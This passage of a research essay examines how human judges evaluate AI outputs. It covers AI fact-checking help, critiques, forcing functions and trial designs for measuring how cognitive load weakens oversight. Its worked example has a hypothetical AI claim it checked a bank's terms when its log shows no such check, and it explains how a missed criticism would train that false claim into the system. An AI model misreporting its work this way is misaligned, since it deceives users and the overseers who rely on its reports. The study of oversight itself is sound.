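Judges may do better with material they can check than with conclusions. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared nine forms of AI help with none in a fact-checking task. People judged whether single sentences from Google's Gemini model were accurate, and could search the web. An AI fact-checker had researched the same sentences, and groups given help saw its search results, the quotations it selected as evidence, its reasoning, its verdict, its confidence or some combination of these. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. It was right about 60% of them.

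People were most accurate overall when they saw only search results with quotations. When the fact-checker's verdict was right, they were correct 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 64% and 62%. People who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were correct around 85% of the time when the verdict was right, but they did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

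The researchers then used the fact-checker's verdict where it was confident. For the other sentences, they used a majority vote of people who had evidence. This combination was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone and 89.3% when the people had no help.

The benefit did not last into a later round with the same pool of raters. Their unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%, and the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the uncertain sentences. Showing the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now lowered overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice. A company that adopts an assistance tool after a successful trial should therefore repeat the trial a few months later with the raters it has by then.

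A critique can be closer to evidence or to a verdict, depending on how the critic writes it. The judge can check "The user says that the interest stays in the account" by finding the sentence it refers to, but has to take "The calculation is unreliable" on trust. The fact-checking results suggest that critiques closer to evidence are safer, although Jain and colleagues did not test critiques directly.

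Telling people what to research, without doing the research for them, has been less successful. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, knew that GPT-4 was usually right, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of research questions, written by GPT-4 and marked by priority. For a Lojban translation, the list began with looking up the exact meanings of the two words on which the choice depended.

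People with the list got 73% right and people without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so on average neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. In the first of two recruitment waves, the list group did slightly but significantly worse. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when people earned a bonus for each correct answer. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong.

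Subject experts reviewed the cases where GPT-4 was wrong and thought each list had at least one question that was likely to lead a non-expert in the right direction, but often fewer than half of the questions were. The same model had written both the answer and the questions, so it may have given low priority to the places where it didn't suspect a mistake. Everyone was also already doing 20 minutes of research, so a list had less to add. A different critic, or one that supplied quotations as well as questions, might have done better.

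### Making judges produce their own alternatives

A company can require judges to think of their own alternatives instead of supplying them. The best-known method is to *consider the opposite*. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies to evaluate, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. People usually think that the study on their own side is better conducted. Asking participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible did not correct this. It worked much better to tell them to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

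In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, considering the opposite again worked better than an appeal to be fair. The researchers got people to do this in two ways, by instructing them to and by giving them material that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Prompts correspond to the instructions and critiques to the material.

Lord's participants cared about the death penalty, but few raters care whether savings double in 12 years or 17. The instruction corrected a tendency to judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. It would help a rater who already liked the fluent answer, but might do little for one who hadn't thought of compound interest.

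More recent work uses *cognitive forcing functions*, which are steps that people have to complete before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them on 214 people using an AI assistant for writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. The assistant produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to answer questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

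The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing cognitive load. Doing both exercises was no better and may have been worse. The assumptions exercise always came first, though, so tiredness or impatience with the second exercise could be the reason. People thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts by raters' preferences would have picked the less effective one.

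HyGene suggests that prompts would suit judges who tend to rush, while lists would suit judges who have too much to keep track of. A judge who stopped searching too early still has room in working memory for more alternatives, so a prompt could send them back to look for some. If working memory is full, being told to think of more may help little, but a list on the screen keeps the alternatives available without the judge having to remember them. None of the studies above varied time pressure or load, so this is only a prediction.

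### How much the judge should read

A longer explanation gives the judge more to check and more to be persuaded by. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning problems. The researchers had planted an error in the conclusion of seven answers and left the reasoning before it intact. The table gives the estimated chance that a person judged an answer correctly, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

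| Length of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

The medium length looks best, but there were only two or three wrong answers of each length on average. The difference could be due to more obvious errors in the medium ones rather than to length. All the answers were also short, at 42 to 150 words. The low figures for wrong answers are the more useful finding. People often accepted both the reasoning and the conclusion, even when the two contradicted each other on the same page.

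These were explanations of answers, and there is no equivalent experiment on critiques. A reasonable starting point is three or four one-sentence criticisms, each quoting the passage it refers to. At 20 words per criticism, that takes 15 to 20 seconds to read. CriticGPT's standard setting produced about four comments per program.

### A worked critique

Suppose a user writes that their savings account pays 6% a year, guaranteed for the first two years, and asks how long the money will take to double if they leave the interest in. An AI system replies, "About 17 years, because 100 divided by 6 is 16.7. I checked your bank's terms, and the rate is fixed until then." This answer has three flaws, and the judge can open a log of everything the system did.

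| Flaw | Criticism | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong method | "This leaves out interest on interest. At a steady 6%, doubling takes about 12 years." | Calculator |
| Missed condition | "The user says that the rate is guaranteed for only two years." | The question |
| False claim | "The log shows no web search and no opened file, so the system did not check the bank's terms." | The log |

With the complete list, a judge can confirm all three flaws in a minute or two. They reject the answer and mark it as both inaccurate and dishonest.

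If the critic misses the false claim, the judge still rejects the answer, so an auditor who looked only at verdicts would see no difference. The omission matters when the system revises its reply to "About 12 years if the rate stays at 6%, though it is guaranteed for only two. I checked your bank's terms." The judge sees that the system has dealt with both criticisms and approves the reply. If the company uses that approval as training data, it rewards the system for claiming a check it never did.

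A prompt gives the judge a chance to catch this. Below the two criticisms, the form could read: "Name another possible problem with this answer that is not listed above. Say where you would check. If you have looked and found nothing, write 'none'." One judge might wonder whether the system checked the terms and open the log. Another might write that the answer should mention tax, which is true but less important.

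The results of Ghosh and colleagues suggest a more specific version that asks about assumptions: "What would have to be true for each sentence of this answer to be right?" The last sentence is right only if the system opened the bank's terms, which the judge can check in the log.

It may be even better to ask the judge the question before showing the list of criticisms. In the experiments on time limits, people who first thought for themselves relied less on bad AI advice than those who saw it immediately. Writing down a doubt first also keeps the judge from losing it when they read the criticisms. This takes extra time on every item, so a company might do it only for answers where missing a flaw would have serious consequences.

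Judges need the option to write "none" because most answers may be sound, and a judge who has to name a flaw will invent one. But judges in a hurry will learn that "none" is the fastest reply. Planting a few answers with a flaw deliberately left off the list would show how often judges looked before writing "none".

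## Testing whether a protocol makes up for load

A protocol makes up for time pressure only if it helps hurried raters more than unhurried ones. A company that can't give its raters more time might give them critiques to compensate. If the critiques raise everyone's accuracy by ten percentage points, hurried raters do better but are still as far behind unhurried ones as before.

### The offset

An experimenter can tell these cases apart with four groups of judges. Two groups work under load and two don't, and one group in each pair gets critiques. All four groups judge the same outputs. The table gives invented figures for the share of wrong outputs that judges reject.

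| | Rested | Under load | Lost to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Critique | 70% | 66% | 4 points |

The *offset* is how much of the harm from load the protocol removes. Load lowers judges' scores by 12 points without critiques and by 4 points with them, so the offset is 12 − 4 = 8 points. If critiques had helped judges equally with and without load, load would have lowered the scores of judges with critiques from 70% to 58%, and the offset would be zero.

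Suppose they fell to 54% instead. That would be a 16-point drop under load, and the offset would be −4. The critiques would be adding to the strain, perhaps because judges have to read and check them as well. Even so, judges under load would do better with critiques (54%) than without (48%). A company that can't improve its working conditions only needs that comparison, but one deciding whether critiques can substitute for better conditions needs the offset.

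The trial should report results on wrong outputs separately, because an overall average can hide a benefit like the one in Recchia and colleagues' first study. The trial also needs correct outputs, since a judge who rejects everything would score perfectly on the wrong ones.

The choice of unit can change whether a protocol appears to make up for load. Suppose a better critique raised accuracy to 90% for rested judges and 82% for judges under load. Load would then lower accuracy by 8 points, compared with 12 without critiques, so the offset would be 4 points. But errors would nearly double with the critique, from 10% to 18%, while errors without critiques rise by less than a third, from 40% to 52%. Measured in log-odds, load lowers accuracy more with this critique (0.68) than without it (0.49). Percentage points suit a company that wants to know how many flawed outputs get through, but the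 experimenter should choose the unit before seeing the data.

A protocol can also produce a positive offset by making rested judges perform worse. If judges with critiques rejected 50% of wrong outputs when rested and 48% under load, the offset would be 10 points even though the critiques made rested judges worse and didn't help judges under load. Readers need all four percentages to distinguish this from a real benefit under load.

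### The nearest experiments

Searches found no experiment that compares judges with and without load, both with and without debate or critiques, though one may exist. A small pilot by Parrish and colleagues came close by testing several time limits with and without arguments, but every limit forced judges to skim.

Three experiments have combined time pressure with other kinds of AI help. Swaroop and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to aliens. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Zhi and colleagues had people write essays as city councillors. The offsets below are calculated from the results of these experiments.

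| Task and help | Lost to time pressure, no help | Lost to time pressure, with help | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions, AI advice from the start (score from 0 to 1) | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Tumour cells, AI estimate (error in percentage points) | 1.74 | 0.49 | 1.25 |
| Essays, chatbot throughout (points) | 3.01 | 1.22 | 1.79 |

All three offsets are positive, which looks encouraging, but each has a problem that a trial of critiques would need to avoid.

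In the prescription experiment, the AI's recommendations alone would have scored 0.70, with or without time pressure. Hurried people could therefore protect their scores by copying the AI, and they agreed with its bad advice more often. When the AI was wrong, its advice may not have made up for any of the effect of time pressure. The estimate of how much the advice made up for time pressure overall is also imprecise, because only about 40 of the 316 participants worked without advice. The paper's standard errors are compatible with a true value from −0.02 to 0.26.

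The tumour experiment shows how easily a researcher could conclude that a protocol makes up for load when the data don't support it. The 28 experts made significantly larger errors under the ten-second timer when they worked alone (p = 0.045, one-sided), but not when they had the AI's estimate. This doesn't show that the AI protected them, because one increase in error can be significant and the other not when they differ only by chance. The proper test compares the two increases directly, and it found no significant difference (p = 0.46). That test may have been weaker than necessary, since its reported degrees of freedom (1 and 108) suggest that it treated the experts' 112 averages as if they came from 112 different people.

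The experts' worst errors showed the opposite pattern and were larger with the timer. In 38 cases, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinical threshold when working alone ended up on the wrong side when shown the AI's faulty estimate. The experts' average error was 27.8 percentage points in the 19 cases with the timer and 19.4 in the 19 without it. With so few cases, the difference could be chance, but it is a reason to look at the AI's mistakes separately even when help seems to reduce the average harm.

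The essay experiment has the strongest statistical evidence that the effect of time depended on the help people had. But given 30 minutes, people did somewhat worse with the chatbot throughout than without it, though the difference was not significant. The chatbot may therefore appear to make up for time pressure partly because it held back people who had plenty of time.

### How many judgements a trial needs

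An offset is harder to detect than an ordinary benefit because it combines four percentages, each with its own random error. For a percentage p, the error depends on p(1 − p). To have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point offset in the first table, at the usual 5% significance level, the trial needs

7.85 × (0.240 + 0.250 + 0.210 + 0.224) / 0.08² ≈ 1,130

independent judgements of wrong outputs in each of the four groups. The numbers in brackets are the values of p(1 − p), and 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The total is about 4,500 judgements, or twice that if half the outputs are sound. At three minutes each, 9,000 judgements would take 450 hours.

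Simpler questions take far less data to answer. A trial could detect the 18-point benefit of critiques under load with about 115 judgements of wrong outputs in each group. A company could easily run that trial, see a large benefit and assume that critiques had made up for the load.

Existing debate experiments are too small to test the offset, even with a time limit added. A trial with 90 independent judgements in each of four groups, roughly the size of Carro and colleagues' groups, would have an 80% chance of detecting an offset of about 28 points. Liu and colleagues planned for 400 people who each judged a single debate. One verdict per person keeps one judge's habits from affecting several results, but the trial described here would need more than 11 times as many people.

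Most companies would ask each person for several verdicts. One person's verdicts tend to be similar, so each extra one adds less information. The total number of verdicts therefore has to be multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the formula from the section on fatigue, where n is the number of wrong outputs each person judges and ρ is the correlation between that person's verdicts. The correlations below are only illustrations.

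| Wrong outputs per person | Correlation | Judgements per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1,130 | 1,130 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1,640 | 164 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 3,170 | 317 |
| 40 | 0.05 | 3,340 | 84 |

Asking each person for 40 verdicts instead of 10 roughly halves the number of people needed but doubles the total number of verdicts. It could also tire the rested group.

The experimenter could need fewer participants by testing each person in several conditions, because differences in skill would then largely cancel out. But people who have worked with timers may keep hurrying without them. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alternating blocks, people who had no advice scored 0.59 with timers and 0.58 without, so the 15-point loss in the larger experiment didn't appear.

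Giving the same person some items with critiques and some without is also risky. In the larger experiment, one group got a random mixture of no advice, advice from the start and advice after a first answer. This group followed bad advice shown from the start more often than people who always got advice that way, but only when there were no timers. A similar effect in a trial of critiques would change the rested group's results more than the others', distorting the offset. Four separate groups are the safest design, although they need the most people.

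The number of different outputs also matters. If a thousand people judged the same ten flawed answers, the result would be precise for those ten, but we would learn little about others. With 100 flawed outputs, each group would judge each one about 11 times.

The outputs should be equally difficult in every group. Duffy, Gussman and Smith (2019), in *Judgments of length in the economics laboratory*, asked 92 people to pick the longest of two to six lines while remembering a number. They were correct 69.6% of the time with one digit to remember and 68.9% with six, a difference of 0.7 points. But the trials with six digits happened to include fewer hard choices. Within the easy, medium and hard choices, the differences were 2.2, 3.2 and 1.5 points. The uneven difficulty had hidden most of a small effect of load, and it could also hide an improvement of a few points from a protocol.

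Even with 1,130 independent judgements per group, a measured offset of zero would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −6 to 6 points. A trial of that size would have only slightly more than a one in four chance of detecting the harmful offset of −4.

### Measuring load, including the load that help adds

The experimenter needs to check that judges were actually under load and that the critiques didn't add to it. One way is to give judges a simple second task, such as reacting to an unrelated signal, because people react more slowly when the main task takes up their attention.

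*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 20 computer science students who read short Java programs. A small motor on the student's arm or shoulder vibrated every three to five seconds, and the student responded by pressing a button worn on the thumb. Each student read three programs with Google's Gemini available on a second screen and three without it, then answered four questions about each program without Gemini.

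Reactions were 11.2% slower overall when the students had AI help. They were 12.7% slower during the reading and still 6.9% slower during the questions, when Gemini was no longer available. White and colleagues suggest that students who had used the AI understood the code less well and so had to work harder to answer. The quiz scores don't support this explanation, since they were nearly the same with AI (3.22 out of 4) and without it (3.23). But about half the quizzes in each condition had perfect scores, so the quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

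Slower reactions are not necessarily bad. A student who compares an AI's explanation with the code line by line is doing more work and may catch more errors. White and colleagues acknowledge that extra load can reflect greater engagement. A judge who checks each criticism against an output would probably react more slowly too, so a trial has to measure accuracy as well as reaction time.

The students didn't notice the difference. After each quiz they filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire that covers mental demand, time pressure and frustration, among other things. Their ratings were not significantly different with AI help (p = 0.18), and neither were their answers to a single question about difficulty. A company that asked raters whether critiques had made their job harder might also be told no, even if the critiques had.

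This weakens one piece of evidence from the previous section. The experiment in which questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance also found no increase in load, but it used the same questionnaire. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the ratings differed between writing tasks (p < 0.001), so the questionnaire can detect some differences. It may still have missed a modest increase from the questions about assumptions.

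Typing can distort reaction times because it can interfere with pressing the button. White and colleagues left out the periods when students were typing, since students typed only when they had AI help. Including those periods would have raised the estimate from 11.2% to 13.5%. The same problem would arise if judges with critiques typed more comments than judges without them.

The second task also adds load, so using it throughout the main trial would make the rested group less rested. A separate small study avoids this. With 20 people who each worked in both conditions, White and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a change in reaction time of about 6%. Measuring whether critiques add load therefore takes far fewer participants than measuring the offset.

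Help also takes time to use. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice, saw an AI's suggestion and then chose again. Adding highlights of the important features to the AI's suggestion made the second choice take 1.9 times as long, adding a bar chart 3.2 times and adding a written explanation 4.0 times. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judging tutoring took about six or seven seconds when they saw only the AI's label, and longer when they also saw highlights or written reasoning.

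A trial of time pressure should give judges the same total time with and without a critique. If judges with critiques get an extra 20 seconds to read them, the trial can't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of the extra time. A company that plans to extend the time limit in practice could add another group that gets the extra 20 seconds but no critique.

People also took about half as long over their second choice when the AI agreed with their first. A critic that reports "no problems found" might similarly lead judges to stop checking early, so a trial should include some flawed outputs in which the critic finds no problems.

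### Observing the comparison set

Accuracy alone can't show whether judges under load weigh fewer alternatives, so a trial can add several measures that each capture part of the comparison set.

The simplest way to measure which alternatives judges consider is to ask them, just after some of their verdicts, to list the possible flaws they considered. Asking beforehand would act as a prompt and could change what they consider. Judges will come to expect the question, so the first few lists are the most informative. Some judges will also think of new flaws while writing the list, or leave out ones they dismissed quickly.

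For judges who had a critique, the useful measure is the number of valid flaws they list that the critique didn't mention. Zhi and colleagues counted arguments this way, using a language model to compare each essay with a fixed list of valid arguments. One of the researchers marked 100 essays by hand and agreed with the model about 95% of the time on whether an argument was present. A company could score judges' lists the same way, as long as people check a sample.

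When the alternatives are already on a screen, software can record which ones people look at. Duffy and colleagues had participants click letters to see lines one at a time. When participants had six digits to remember, they made about a third of a click fewer per trial and looked at fewer different lines. A rating page could keep each candidate answer or piece of evidence closed until the judge opens it. This adds work, though, and opening an item doesn't prove that the judge weighed it.

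Probability estimates are a less direct measure. The experimenter describes at least three possibilities, only one of which can be true, and asks for the probability of each on a separate screen. For the savings answer, the possibilities might be that it has no serious flaw, or that its worst flaw is the calculation, a false claim about checking the bank's terms, or something else. If load makes people compare each possibility with fewer alternatives, the total should rise further above 100%. In Sprenger and colleagues' experiments, the increase was only one to three points per possibility, so a small trial could easily miss it.

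The most useful measure for critiques is how often judges catch a planted flaw that no critique mentions. Suppose the savings answer uses the wrong method and also claims a check that never happened, but the critique points out only the wrong method. Judges have to mark every flaw they find rather than just reject the answer. The figures below, again invented, are for the false claim.

| | Rested | Under load | Lost to load |
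|---|---|---|---|
| No critique | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Critique of the method only | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

The offset for the unmentioned flaw is −10 points. In the same trial, the offset for verdicts could be positive, because the critique gives judges under load a good reason to reject the answer. The critique would then make up for load on the flaws it lists but make load more harmful for the flaws it omits.

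### Narrowing or something else?

Suppose rested judges reject 60% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones, and under load they reject only 48% of flawed ones. A narrowing of the alternatives they consider could cause this drop, but so could several other changes. The percentages in the table are examples, and the one for a changed threshold is calculated from the standard signal detection model.

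| What load does | Flawed outputs rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrows the comparison set | 48% | 10% or less | Judges list fewer possible flaws and think the output more likely to be sound |
| Makes judges want stronger evidence before rejecting | 48% | 6% | Judges list as many flaws and give similar probabilities, but approve more |
| Makes judges read less carefully | 48% | About 10% | Judges can't answer questions about what the output said |
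| Makes judges approve one item in five unread | 48% | 8% | Some verdicts are very fast, and judges miss obvious flaws too |

Random guessing is easier to rule out. If judges guessed at random on some items, the share of flawed outputs they rejected would move from 60% towards 50%, but could not fall to 48%. They would also reject sound outputs more often.

The rejection rates don't separate the other explanations well, because telling 6% from 8% would take thousands of judgements of sound outputs. The trial therefore has to rely on the last column. Asking for a probability as well as a verdict is particularly useful, since a judge who has only changed their threshold for approval should still give about the same probabilities. Narrowing should raise confidence in a usually reliable system and noisier memory should lower it, so measuring confidence also separates those two explanations.

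Careless reading is harder to distinguish from narrowing, because a judge who misses the sentence about leaving the interest in the account will probably also list fewer flaws. A short memory test can help distinguish them. Zhi and colleagues asked people to summarise each of the seven documents after they finished their essays. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 2.03 out of 7, and those who never had it scored 2.99. If judges under load remember the output as well as rested judges but list fewer flaws, careless reading is an unlikely explanation.

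An experimenter could also compare two kinds of partial help for judges under load. Some judges would see a note that names a possible flaw but not its location, such as "The system may not have done what it says it did." Others would see the relevant sentence highlighted, with no comment. Naming the flaw should help more if the judges hadn't thought of it, and highlighting should help more if they had skipped the sentence. The test is imperfect because a highlight also suggests that something is wrong.

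Critiques also make the effect of load harder to measure, because a judge can reach the right verdict simply by copying the critic. In the previous section's example, judges who always believed the critic would reject 80% of flawed outputs and 20% of sound ones whether rested or exhausted, so load would appear to do no harm. To detect this, the trial should include false criticisms of sound outputs and check whether judges accept more of them under load, just as hurried people accepted more bad advice in the prescription experiment.

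### Will help still work under load?

Some protocols might help only judges who have attention to spare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell's idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Their idea is about differences in ability, but load might push a capable judge below the same threshold. The judge would then have two sets of arguments to read and no good way to choose between them, and the offset would be negative.

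Lee (2019), in *An indirect debiasing method*, found that pattern with a very different kind of help. Lee told business students that 17.6% of the people in a group were professors. The students then read a description of one member who sounded like a professor, and estimated the probability that this person was one. People usually pay too little attention to the percentage in such problems. Before the task, half the students had seen words like "probability" and "ratio" flash on a screen for 20 milliseconds each, too briefly to notice. While making the estimate, the students held either two or nine digits in mind.

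| | Two digits | Nine digits |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 79.9% | 75.1% |
| Cue | 51.2% | 75.1% |

The cue lowered the estimate by almost 29 points under light load but had no effect under heavy load (p = 0.002 for the difference), so it didn't make up for load at all. If lower estimates count as better, the offset is about −29 points.

This result points to a possible problem with critiques, but it is weak grounds for predicting their effect. A critique states a flaw openly, whereas these students didn't know they had received a cue, and many effects of such hidden cues have failed to replicate. Lower estimates also aren't necessarily more accurate, because the right answer depends partly on how many non-professors would fit the description.

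Lee left 13 students out of the main analysis because they remembered four or fewer of the nine digits. The results were much the same with them included, but a trial of critiques should avoid such exclusions because they remove people only from the heavy-load group, which may make the groups no longer comparable. Lee also suggests that heavy load stopped students from connecting the percentage, near the start of the text, with the description near the end. If so, careless reading could explain the result, and a critique that put the two facts side by side might still have worked.

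Cognitive load seems to interfere less with people's use of alternatives that stay on the screen. *Context effects on choice under cognitive load* (2022) reports an experiment in which 96 people did simulated grocery shopping, choosing among three options that differed in price and quality. On half the trials, they also had to remember a telephone number. The experiment tested decoys, which are extra options that change people's preferences between the others. For example, a product may look more attractive beside one that costs the same but is worse. Decoys had large effects, and the data favoured the conclusion that load made no difference to them.

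So people under load can still compare the options shown to them, at least when each option consists of just two numbers. That is encouraging for protocols that give judges a list of possible flaws, but it also means that a poorly chosen alternative can still mislead a distracted judge. In a debate, a weak argument for one answer might make the other look stronger than it is.

People can see the right option and still choose wrongly. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, about 97% of the wrong choices came on trials where the person had looked at the longest line, which was the correct answer. People with six digits to remember also chose slightly worse among the lines they had seen. In this task, looking at fewer options explained little of the harm from memory load. It might explain more when judges have to think of the options themselves, because the experiment never had more than six lines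 and each was always a click away.

Participants could see only one line at a time and had to remember the others, while the shoppers had all their options described to them at once. This may be why load harmed one kind of choice but did not change the decoy effect, though the tasks differ in many other ways. A trial of critiques could test this explanation. Half the judges with critiques would keep the list on the screen until they gave a verdict, and the other half would read it first and then judge without it. If critiques offset more of the effect of load when the list stays visible, they probably help by taking the place of working memory. A company could then get some of the benefit just by changing the layout of the rating page.
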